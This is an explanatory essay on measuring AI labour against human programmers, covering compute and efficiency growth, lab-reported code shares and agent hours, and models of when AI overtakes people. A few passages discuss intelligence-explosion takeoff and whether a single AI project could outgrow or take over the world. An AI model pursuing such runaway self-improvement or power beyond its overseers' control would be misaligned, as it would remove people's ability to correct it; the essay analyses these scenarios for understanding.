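# Whether growth in AI output or faster hardware decides when AI labour overtakes human programmers

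## AI labour, output and hardware speed

AI labour is the useful work that artificial intelligence systems do in a given time. In software development, it has grown from completing single lines of code to carrying out whole programming tasks, and part of it now goes into building new AI systems. One common explanation of how this labour might overtake that of human programmers is that AI output keeps growing until it exceeds what people produce. Another is that hardware makes AI systems so fast that people cannot keep up. The two explanations overlap, and both use terms that writers understand in several senses.

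The shift is already well under way inside the companies that build AI. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic reports that AI's share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also reports that, in August 2026, AI completed just 26% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision. At OpenAI, the average worker spent less than 10% of their tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) on the coding agent Codex through August 2025. Codex is now every department's main AI tool, according to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*.

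A laboratory might employ 1,000 programmers and also run AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. If the agents finish as much work in a month, at equal quality, as 200 more full-time programmers would, their labour amounts to 200 human-programmer equivalents, one-sixth of the laboratory's total. The laboratory can raise the agents' contribution by buying more chips, replacing its chips with faster ones or installing a better model. These changes affect different parts of the calculation, though any of them might be described as "faster AI".

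### Counting AI labour

The shortest definition multiplies two factors. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes AI labour as

L = C × A

where C is the computing power that goes to AI workers and A is software efficiency, the amount of AI work that one unit of computing power yields. A second definition is closer to how a manager would count staff:

AI labour = copies × serial speed × quality

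A copy is one running instance of an AI system. Serial speed is how fast that copy works relative to a human, and quality is the value of its work relative to a programmer's.

The two definitions agree, and a few lines of algebra show why. Suppose that one copy working at human speed needs c units of computing power, and that a copy working s times faster needs about s times as much. Computing power C then supports C / (s × c) copies. Multiply that number by the speed s and the quality q, and the speed cancels:

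AI labour = C / (s × c) × s × q = C × (q / c)

Software efficiency A is therefore q / c. It rises when a copy needs less computing power for the same work or does better work with the same computing power. Serial speed has no effect on the total, because a laboratory that speeds up its copies on fixed hardware can run fewer of them.

Chan and colleagues estimate how many human researchers a developer's AI systems could match by dividing the tokens the developer can generate in a day by the tokens a model uses to do one researcher-day of work. They estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced an average of 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the two gives 20 million researcher-equivalents, which they say could be off by a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that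 a future AI system as good as an expert would need about as much computing power to run as current ones.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) used a similar method and reached a lower central estimate. It put OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day and converted this into workers in two ways. The first assumed that humans think at roughly 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in a working day, which would make the output equal to 80 million people. The second used software tasks with known human completion times, on which GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to match a working day, implying 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The top of that interval is about 750 times the bottom, so even the current size of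 AI labour is known only very roughly.

The estimate covers only tasks that AI systems can already perform, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it ignores how fast the systems run. Leaving out speed makes little difference to a total, for the algebraic reason already given. Leaving out the tasks that AI cannot do is more serious, because OpenAI's models could not have taken over the jobs of 7 million people. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation, distinguishes growth on the "intensive margin", where more digital workers do tasks that AI can already perform, from growth on the "extensive margin", where AI becomes able to perform a larger share of tasks.

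Quality is the hardest factor to measure, because multiplying the factors lets quantity make up for low quality without limit. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that by this logic enough first-year computer-science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, describe a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat tens of thousands of people who analysed and voted on their moves, with four world-class players suggesting options. A figure in human-programmer equivalents is therefore most reliable for work that an ordinary programmer could do and that a manager can divide into separate tasks.

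### How the growth of the factors combines

When two quantities multiply, their proportional growth rates add, so g(L) = g(C) + g(A), where g is the continuous growth rate. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power available for running AI models grows about 2.5-fold a year. For software efficiency, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses a cautious 3-fold a year, based on measurements of models with published weights. A 2.5-fold rise is 1.3 doublings and a 3-fold rise is 1.6, which add up to 2.9 doublings, or a factor of 7.5. At that pace, the agents that did the work of 200 programmers would do the work of 1,500 a year later, provided the laboratory had enough suitable tasks for them.

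This combined rate is output growth, the rate at which AI labour increases from all causes. Estimates vary widely, mostly because of the software term. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a 10-fold yearly gain in efficiency, which they infer from falling prices, and so arrive at 25-fold growth in what they call the AI population. Chan and colleagues cite research in which the price of a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, partly because hardware became cheaper. Tadepalli finds that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

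The product of computing power and software efficiency is also called effective compute. Tadepalli applies the term to the chips that run automated researchers and measures it in researcher-equivalents, so it means the same as the supply of AI labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse apply it to training, the process that creates a model, where it means the amount of raw computation that would have produced the same model without any improvement in algorithms. They put its growth at over 10-fold a year, from 4.5-fold growth in physical computation and 3-fold growth in efficiency. Growth figures for the two are not interchangeable, because effective compute for training mainly determines how good the next model is, while effective compute for running models determines how much work the current one does.

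### What "faster hardware" can mean

A claim that faster hardware will let AI overtake human programmers may refer to serial speed, which is how fast a single copy of a model works. A copy that runs at ten times human speed does in one day what takes a programmer two working weeks. Serial speed depends on the chip, the size of the model and how its software uses memory. Doubling a chip's arithmetic speed may not double the speed of a copy. Epoch AI points out that when a model works with a long text, the bottleneck is typically how quickly the chip can move data in and out of memory.

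The phrase may also refer to price-performance, the computation that a dollar of hardware buys. MacAskill and Moorhouse use a yearly improvement of about 1.35-fold, and *From AGI to ASI* uses about 1.5-fold. Better price-performance makes AI labour cheaper, but it doesn't increase the amount of AI labour until somebody spends money on the hardware.

People also say that hardware is getting faster when they mean that the compute stock, the total computing power available to a laboratory or to the world, is growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite figures showing that the stock of Nvidia's AI chips has grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Dividing this by their 1.35-fold gain in price-performance leaves a factor of about 1.7 a year that came from buyers spending more. Some laboratories have increased their spending faster. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 finding that Anthropic's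 spending on computing power grows 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold.

Confusing investment with physical computing power leads to calculation errors. *From AGI to ASI* uses 2.5 for growth in investment, while MacAskill and Moorhouse use it for growth in physical computing power. If investment grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.5 times as much, computing power grows 3.75-fold. With 3-fold efficiency gains, AI labour would then grow about 11-fold a year, instead of the 7.5-fold that results when computing power itself grows 2.5-fold.

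### More copies or faster copies

Suppose the laboratory runs 100 copies at human speed and then replaces its chips with ones twice as fast. It can run 200 copies at the old speed, or keep 100 copies and run each at double speed. If quality stays the same, AI labour doubles either way. (It could also let each copy reason for longer before answering, and take the gain as quality.)

If a bug takes one AI copy a day to fix at normal speed, 200 copies at that speed can clear a backlog of 200 unrelated bugs in a day. So can 100 copies at double speed, because each can fix two bugs one after the other. The results differ for a job of ten one-day steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Doubling the speed cuts that job from ten days to five, but adding copies doesn't shorten it because they can't work on dependent steps at the same time.

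Growth models use an exponent, λ, to represent how progress scales with the number of researchers working at the same time. When λ is below 1, as Ord explains, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles progress, because they duplicate one another's work and need coordination. With an illustrative λ of 0.5, twice as many AI copies would make only 1.4 times the progress. Doubling their speed instead would double progress, because the same team would do two months of work in each calendar month. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (July 2026) goes further and proposes a limit on how well research inputs can work in parallel, which rises only as the technology for dividing and recombining work improves.

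Higher serial speed helps more than the same labour in extra copies when the work is mostly reasoning and writing code, but it helps little when the work is mostly waiting. A program that takes an hour to test still takes an hour when the AI that wrote it thinks ten times faster, unless the same hardware also speeds up the test. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can last three months or more.

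### A level and a growth rate

"AI is ten times faster" describes a level, while "AI gets two times faster each year" describes a growth rate. The two are easy to confuse in conversation, and confusing them changes the answer to whether output growth or faster hardware decides when AI labour overtakes human programmers.

Ten AI copies that each match a human programmer in quality and run at ten times human speed do the work of 100 human programmers. They outproduce a firm of 50 programmers from the first day, but never a laboratory of 1,000, because their number and speed stay fixed. A single copy that starts at human speed and doubles its speed every year does the work of only 8 programmers after three years, but if the doubling continues, it passes 100 during the seventh year and 1,000 during the tenth.

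Whether output growth or faster hardware decides when AI labour overtakes human programmers has a definite answer only once "faster hardware" is defined. It might mean that AI systems already have a large speed advantage, which multiplies AI labour once and can bring the date of overtaking forward. It might instead mean that hardware improves every year. Those gains are already part of output growth, so they cannot be an alternative to it. They add to gains in software efficiency, and their importance depends on their share of the total.

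### Good's argument and Bostrom's equation

In 1965, before there was data on the question, the statistician I. J. Good argued that AI work could feed its own growth. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he reasoned, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His premise concerns the quality of design work and requires no particular hardware speed. It leaves open how much each improvement contributes to the next. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), which reprints Good's central paragraph, makes this its main question and examines the returns on faster minds and on larger populations of minds separately.

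Hardware had a larger role in some of the first mathematical models. Ord notes that Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec around 2000 wrote equations in which AI labour speeds up Moore's law, the long-run trend towards cheaper and denser chips. In those models, faster hardware also increases AI labour.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument into a general form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, gives his equation as

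rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, whether people or AI systems supply it. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. If AI supplies most of the effort, optimization power rises with the system's ability. Ability then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant. If recalcitrance rises in step with ability, the two increases cancel and ability grows at a constant rate.

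Bostrom applied the equation to takeoff, the period in which AI goes from matching humans at some work to far exceeding them. He called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, partly because he expected optimization power to climb more steeply after what he called the crossover, the point when the system's own work becomes the main driver of its improvement.

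AI labour enters this equation as optimization power, while hardware affects both optimization power and recalcitrance. More chips can run more AI workers, which adds optimization power, and Bostrom thought hardware might also have low recalcitrance, since a project could expand by orders of magnitude simply by buying more. A participant in the reading group replied that a project would probably have already used any such reserve of hardware to reach human level, and that using it up is a one-off event. This is a persuasive argument against a sudden jump at human level, but it applies less to a compute stock that grows 2.3-fold every year, where what matters is how long the growth can continue.

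## What counts as overtaking human programmers

"Overtaking human programmers" could mean Bostrom's crossover, but that is a demanding measure. It concerns what makes an AI system improve, whereas a finance director may only want to know whether an agent costs less than a programmer. These two events could be years apart, so forecasters need to say which measure they are using when they predict when AI labour will overtake human labour. Five measures cover most of what people mean.

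| Measure | AI has overtaken human programmers when |
|---|---|
| Share of code written | AI writes more than half of the lines that enter a codebase in a given period |
| Cost of a finished task | a working result from AI, including the human time that goes into checking it, costs less than a programmer's pay for the same result |
| Quantity of labour | AI labour, in human-programmer equivalents, exceeds the number of full-time programmers |
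| Share of progress caused | AI's own work accounts for more than half of the improvement in AI systems |
| Removal test | losing the AI would slow the work more than losing the programmers |

Suppose the laboratory with 1,000 programmers now runs 30,000 agents at once and AI writes 80% of its new code. AI has then overtaken the programmers on share of code. Whether it has overtaken them on the other measures depends on what the code is worth, what it costs and how much of it would exist without the programmers.

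### Share of code written

In October 2024 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated more than 25% of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Google has since reported 50% and then 75%, so by its own count AI now writes most of its new code.

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic explains that its figure of over 80% for May 2026 is the share of lines of code merged into production (the software it runs) that it can attribute to Claude, its family of AI models. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code. The lower figure is conservative because Anthropic's attribution method misses some of Claude's lines, and the remaining lines include auto-generated files that nobody typed.

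A share also doesn't show how much the total has grown. Anthropic's typical engineer merged 8 times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% was 1.6 times the engineer's total daily output in 2024. Even allowing for the auto-generated files, most of Claude's code seems to have added to the earlier volume instead of replacing it.

AI can write half the lines of code well before it does half the work, because more lines may not mean more useful work. If an agent solves one problem in 500 lines and a programmer solves an equally important one in 50, AI has written 91% of the code and solved half the problems. Anthropic accepts that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

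### The cost of a finished task

An agent may fail several times before it succeeds, and somebody has to check each attempt. If attempts are independent and the checker catches every failure, the average cost of a success is

cost per finished task = (computing cost + checking cost per attempt) / success rate

Suppose a programmer costs $100 an hour and needs eight hours for a task, so the task costs $800. An agent's attempt uses $40 of computing power, takes the programmer an hour to check and succeeds half the time. The finished task costs ($40 + $100) / 0.5 = $280, so AI has overtaken on cost. If checking takes four hours, the cost rises to $880 and the programmer is cheaper. Hardware with twice the price-performance would cut the computing cost to $20 per attempt, but the finished task would still cost $840.

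The laboratories publish some of the numbers needed for this comparison. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median member of its research organisation, ranked by use of agents, was using more than $600 of AI computation a day by mid-August 2026, and the 90th percentile was above $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates come to $150,000 and $1.75 million. OpenAI values the computation at the prices it charges outside customers, which may differ from its own costs. The figures also leave out the number of tasks completed, so they can't show whether a task costs less when AI does it than when a researcher does.

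One of Anthropic's experiments comes closer. The company had Claude-based agents research whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. It scored results by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 an hour. At the illustrative wage of $100 an hour, the two researchers' week would have cost about $8,000. The agents cost more in total but closed much more of the gap.

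People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Having a numerical score also keeps the cost of checking low, which favours AI. The experiment is good evidence that agents can be worth their price on well-specified research, but it doesn't establish the cost of ordinary programming work.

### The quantity of labour

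If each of the hypothetical laboratory's 30,000 AI agents does 2% of a programmer's work, AI labour equals that of 600 human programmers. The laboratory's 1,000 human programmers still do most of the work, even though AI writes 80% of the code. If each agent does 5% of a programmer's work, AI labour equals that of 1,500 programmers and has overtaken human labour.

An agent's break-even value is one-thirtieth of a programmer, or about 0.033. A modest error in estimating an agent's value can therefore reverse the answer, and we could not detect that error from the number of agents or the share of code.

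The figure of 30,000 agents is close to a real one. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic had about that many agents doing research and engineering at any given time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform. The count does not include an estimate of what each agent is worth.

Anthropic and OpenAI also compare the hours agents run with the hours people work. OpenAI reports that until June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for less time in total than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agent hours at Anthropic passed human hours in March 2026. By August, the agents that employees direct personally ran for six times as many hours as the employees worked.

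AI has therefore overtaken people in hours worked at both companies. It has also overtaken them in human-equivalent hours at OpenAI only if an hour of agent time is worth more than about a third of a human hour. At Anthropic the threshold would be about a sixth, if the sixfold ratio held for the whole staff.

Business Today also reports that Anthropic's agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. If an agent is active for only a fifth of the time, it has to work at a sixth of a programmer's rate while active to average one-thirtieth overall.

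The value of an agent varies widely with the task. Anthropic regularly gives its models code that trains a small AI model and asks them to make it run faster. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview sped the code up about 52-fold, while Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. One agent can be worth more than one programmer on a job like this, but it may be worth very little in deciding what a team should build next quarter. An agent's average value across the whole laboratory therefore depends on the mix of tasks.

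What counts as overtaking also depends on whether anyone would have paid for the tasks. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors at Anthropic. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years, so it counts as four programmer-years if measured by human time. But Anthropic gives it as an example of work that people wouldn't otherwise have done, so the company presumably didn't value it at four years of an engineer's salary.

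Another way to estimate AI labour is to compare how much people produce with and without AI. If staff produce u times as much with AI, it adds the equivalent of u − 1 programmers per person, so AI labour overtakes human labour when u passes 2. In the invented laboratory, u is 1.6 when an agent is worth 0.02 of a programmer and 2.5 when an agent is worth 0.05.

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4 times. If that were accurate, AI labour would be three times as large as human labour. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

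METR (2026), an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, was more critical of an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. METR concluded that the results provided little evidence about the level of risk because of the sample size, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. The last problem also applies to the March poll.

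Kwa, a researcher at METR, started instead from the eightfold rise in merged code (Kwa 2026). He assumed that a line of code was as useful and concise as before 2025, and applied several standard economic models. Under every model, coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's total effective output, even though coding is only part of a researcher's job. That would be enough for AI labour to have overtaken human programmers at Anthropic. Kwa presents this conclusion as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it.

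His assumption about lines is the weak point, because agents may write longer code or take on less valuable work. An uplift above 2 at Anthropic is plausible on this evidence, but a poll and a line count both measure it only indirectly.

### The share of progress caused

If the "main" driver of a system's improvement is the one that causes more than half of it, a system reaches Bostrom's crossover when it causes more than half of its own improvement. To tell whether AI has reached that point, we have to estimate how fast it would have improved without its own help.

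Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is relevant to this measure. Raj explains that it rates research and development tasks on a scale that Epoch AI devised, from AL0, where AI is not involved, to AL5, where AI works without a human in the loop. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic describes as Claude "leading", AI completes most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.

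The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, but Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous* (2026) gave the same 26% figure.

The index measures the share of work, which may differ greatly from the share of progress. Claude's 26% of the work might cause 5% of the improvement in Anthropic's models if it consists mostly of routine maintenance, or half if it includes the discovery of a much better training method.

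METR examined progress more directly in a November 2026 study. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research and development.

Those two estimates give a rough figure for the share of progress caused by AI. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic makes two units of progress in the time it once took to make one. AI accounts for 80% of the additional unit, or 40% of the new total, which falls short of the crossover. METR thought the speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, which would put the share between 18% and 53%. These shares may be too low because they leave out what AI was already contributing before October 2025. METR also considers the 80% highly uncertain.

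METR had access to unreleased benchmark scores and interviewed Anthropic's researchers, but readers cannot repeat its analysis. Diario Popular reports that METR acknowledged that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

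METR's study concerns the pace of progress, so it does not verify the figures for code share, agent numbers or AI-led work. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI produce those figures themselves, and no outside body has checked them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed outside evaluators who would monitor the company's metrics.

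Katja Grace, an AI researcher who led an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, objected that he gave no quantitative sense of where the crossover lies or how much optimization power would grow. She thought one of the two would have to be unusual for a single project to take over the world. Many projects receive increasing effort without ever rivalling the rest of the world as a source of useful inputs. Her criticism was that Bostrom's arguments were too qualitative to distinguish AI from other technologies, not that his conclusion was false.

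Any measure of when AI overtakes human programmers has to specify whose work AI must exceed. Tomasik, in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, repeats J. Storrs Hall's argument that an AI improving itself into a world superpower would have to outpace an economy of 7 billion people, along with its natural resources and physical capital. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) uses a much smaller comparison, saying that leading laboratories had only a few hundred people working on software research and development.

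AI labour could exceed the work of those few hundred people while contributing little to the design and manufacture of chips. Forethought therefore treats software, chip technology and chip production as separate feedback loops, each with its own transition from human-driven to AI-driven progress. The software loop is the relevant one for when AI overtakes programmers, while Hall's comparison suits the question of whether one AI project could outgrow the world.

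Forethought also locates the transition by comparing how much 1% more AI workers would raise the pace of progress with how much 1% more human workers would. Economists call each effect an elasticity. The transition begins when the AI effect exceeds one-tenth of the human effect and ends when it exceeds nine-tenths, though Forethought describes these thresholds as arbitrary. A natural crossover point on this scale is where the two effects are equal.

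In the invented laboratory, 1% more of either kind of worker means 300 more agents or 10 more programmers. Suppose their contributions add up. If each agent is worth 0.02 of a programmer, the 300 agents contribute as much as 6 programmers. The ratio of AI to human contributions is then 6 to 10, or 0.6, and the laboratory is partway through the transition. If each agent is worth 0.05 of a programmer, the 300 agents contribute as much as 15 programmers, the ratio is 1.5, and AI has passed the crossover.

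The result changes if the existing agents already produce as much code as the programmers can review. Another 300 agents would then add almost nothing, and the ratio would fall towards zero, even though the existing 30,000 would still do the work of 1,500 programmers. This is realistic, since Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

A laboratory could estimate the ratio by giving some teams more agents and others more staff, then comparing their progress. That would answer the part of Grace's objection about where the crossover lies, at least for software in that laboratory. It would not show how much optimization power would grow after the crossover.

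### The removal test

AI has overtaken human programmers on the removal test if losing all the agents would slow the laboratory's work more than losing all the programmers would. In other words, the agents alone would get more done than the programmers alone.

If each agent is worth 0.05 of a programmer and needs no help, the agents would produce 1,500 programmer equivalents and the programmers 1,000, so AI would have overtaken them. But if only a fifth of the agents' work would reach a usable result without people to set tasks, answer questions and check the work, removing the programmers would cut the laboratory's output from 2,500 equivalents to 300, while removing the agents would cut it only to 1,000.

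The programmers would then matter more than the agents, even though AI labour was 50% larger than human labour. The agents would matter more only if they kept more than two-thirds of their output when working alone.

Current agents still depend on people to direct their research. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. People still set the company's research priorities and decide which results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text that agents produced.

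Over the preceding six months, humans had intervened at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. The figure covers only successful tasks, so it leaves out those where the agent failed even with help. But an intervention might be a single sentence, and the figure does not show how many tasks would have failed without help.

Anthropic has some evidence that AI could often supply the missing judgement when a researcher goes wrong, but would usually do worse than a researcher who is right. It collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models to suggest a next step from the same position. Another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice 64% of the time. When Anthropic repeated the test on 127 moments where the researcher had made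 a strong choice, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20% of the time.

People have already started to withdraw from a few jobs. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped its sessions. OpenAI links the decline to agents' skill at troubleshooting. AI may therefore pass the removal test for technical support long before it passes the test for a whole laboratory.

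The answer also depends on how long the removal lasts. If the programmers left for an afternoon, the agents could continue with the tasks they already had. After a month, the agents would probably have run out of well-specified work. Losing the agents might cause the most disruption in the first few days, while programmers got used to writing code by hand again. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they hadn't written any code themselves for about five months.

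A fair test would also remove every AI model at once. Programmers who lost only one coding agent would presumably switch to another, so the disruption would understate how much a laboratory relied on AI. OpenAI saw a similar shift in experiments on models after it placed security restrictions on Astra, then its most advanced model, in August 2026. Over the following week, in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline.

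Growth in AI labour can change the result of the removal test if agents can still do some of their work without people. If they could still do a fifth of it, ten times as many agents would do the work of 3,000 programmers on their own, overtaking the 1,000 human programmers. If they could do none of it, neither more agents nor faster chips could make AI overtake human programmers on this measure.

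## How growth and starting level set the date of overtaking

The date of overtaking depends on how far AI labour starts below human labour and how fast it grows. In the hypothetical laboratory, agents that keep a fifth of their output when working alone do the work of 300 programmers. Their labour must grow 3.3-fold to match the laboratory's staff of 1,000, which takes about ten months if it quadruples every year and three years if it grows by half every year.

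The calculation is simplest for the quantity of labour. A stricter measure widens the gap between AI and human labour, and for these agents the removal test makes it five times as wide.

### The date under steady growth

Let L be AI labour today and H human labour today. AI labour grows at a continuous rate a, and human labour at a continuous rate h. A continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple, so fourfold growth has a rate of ln 4, or 1.39, and 4% growth has a rate of ln 1.04, or 0.039. After t years, AI labour is L × e^(at) and human labour is H × e^(ht). Setting the two equal and taking logarithms gives the date of overtaking:

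T = ln(H / L) / (a − h)

Suppose AI labour is one-hundredth of human labour and grows 4-fold a year, while human labour grows 4% a year. Then the time to overtaking, T, is 4.61 / 1.35, or about 3.4 years. The gap shrinks from 100-fold to 26-fold after one year, 6.8-fold after two and 1.8-fold after three, and it closes about five months later.

A hundredfold gap is realistic for some comparisons. Epoch AI notes that the world's working population is about 100 times larger than the 7 million digital workers it estimated for OpenAI. It also puts the combined staff of the frontier laboratories at around 10,000, which is 700 times smaller than that estimate. On the tasks that AI can already do, OpenAI's digital workers in 2025 were still far fewer than the world's workers but already outnumbered the laboratories' own staff.

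Now suppose new chips double the speed of every copy without reducing the number of copies. AI labour doubles once and then grows at the old rate. In general, a one-off speedup by a factor m brings the date forward by

ln(m) / (a − h)

which is the time that ordinary growth would have taken to supply the same factor. In the example, doubling the speed saves about 0.5 years. Raising growth from 4-fold to 8-fold a year saves about 1.2 years.

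Faster growth saves more time here because its benefit compounds. The speedup makes AI labour twice as large as it would otherwise have been at every date, while the higher growth rate makes it twice as large after one year, four times as large after two and eight times as large after three. The two changes lead to overtaking at the same time if the gap is about 7.7-fold, which takes exactly one year to close at the higher rate. If the gap is smaller, the speedup leads to overtaking sooner.

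The hypothetical laboratory is well below that threshold if each of its 30,000 agents is worth 0.02 of a programmer. Its agents would then do the work of 600 programmers, so chips that double their speed would take AI past the 1,000 human programmers on the day the laboratory installs them. Growth of 8-fold a year would take three months to do the same. A one-off gain in serial speed from faster hardware can therefore decide the date for a laboratory already close to parity, but growth matters more for one that starts a hundredfold behind.

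The value of a speedup also depends on how fast AI labour is already growing. The figures below assume a hundredfold gap and 4% growth in human labour.

| Yearly growth in AI labour | Years until overtaking | Years saved by doubling speed once | Years for AI's share of labour to go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 12.6 | 1.9 | 12.0 |
| 4-fold | 3.4 | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| 8-fold | 2.3 | 0.3 | 2.2 |
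| 25-fold | 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

Doubling the speed brings overtaking forward by almost two years when AI labour grows by half each year, but by less than three months when it grows 25-fold each year. A speed advantage therefore matters more if growth is slow.

The last column shows how abrupt the change would be. AI's share of all labour rises from 10% to 90% when the ratio of AI to human labour goes from 1/9 to 9, an 81-fold increase. At 4-fold growth this takes about 3.3 years, whatever the starting level of AI labour. A one-off speedup can raise the ratio in a single step, but the rest of the increase takes as long as it would have without the speedup.

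Errors in the starting level matter less than their size suggests, because the formula takes the logarithm of the gap. The 750-fold uncertainty in Epoch AI's count of digital workers moves the date by 4.9 years at 4-fold growth and by 2.1 years at 25-fold growth. Epoch AI notes that dividing OpenAI's computing power by the estimated computing power of a human brain would give about 100,000 workers, one-seventieth of its central estimate. Using that method instead would delay overtaking by about 3.2 years at 4-fold growth.

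### When growth slows

If AI labour grows at a steady rate higher than that of human labour, it eventually closes any gap, but if its growth slows, it may never do so.

Suppose the human workforce is fixed and AI labour starts with a continuous growth rate of ln 4 a year, but that rate decays continuously at 0.4 a year. Each year's growth rate is then about two-thirds of the previous year's. AI labour grows 3.1-fold in the first year, 2.2-fold in the second and 1.7-fold in the third. It is 20 times its starting size after five years and 30 times after ten. The growth rate summed over all future years is ln 4 / 0.4 = 3.47, so the total gain approaches a limit of e^3.47, or 32-fold.

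AI labour that started at one-hundredth of human labour would grow 32-fold and level off at about a third of human labour. To overtake, it would need a one-off speedup of just over 3-fold (100 / 32 = 3.125). Near this threshold, a small difference in speedup has a large effect on the date. With a 3.2-fold speedup, AI overtakes after about 12.5 years, and with a 4-fold speedup after 6.6. Under steady 4-fold growth, the same difference in speedup would change the date by only two months.

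Growth in the human workforce also matters more in this case. If it is 4% a year, AI labour gains on human labour for about nine years and then loses ground, because AI labour's growth has dropped below 4%. AI labour can gain at most about 20-fold relative to human labour, so the speedup would have to be almost 5-fold for AI to overtake. Even then, AI's lead would be temporary unless something else raised its growth again.

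The general condition is that, at some date,

accumulated AI growth × one-off gains > starting gap × accumulated human growth

AI labour can overtake human programmers without growing at a constant percentage. If it quadruples in the first year and then increases by the same absolute amount every year, its growth rate falls towards zero, but it still catches up with a fixed workforce 100 times its original size after 33 years. It fails to overtake only if its growth fades so quickly that the total increase never closes the initial gap.

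Growth in one input has already slowed. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. The growth rate dropped once and then stayed fairly stable, unlike the steady decay in the example, though a few years of data can't rule out such a decay.

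### MacAskill and Moorhouse's comparison

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues numerically that growth in AI labour will far exceed growth in human labour. It covers research worldwide, not just programming. Its measure is close to the quantity of labour, because it defines parity as the point when AI contributes as much as doubling the number of human researchers would.

MacAskill and Moorhouse get their 25-fold yearly growth in AI research effort by multiplying 10-fold growth in effective training compute by 2.5-fold growth in computing power for running models. The number of human researchers grows by at most 4% a year.

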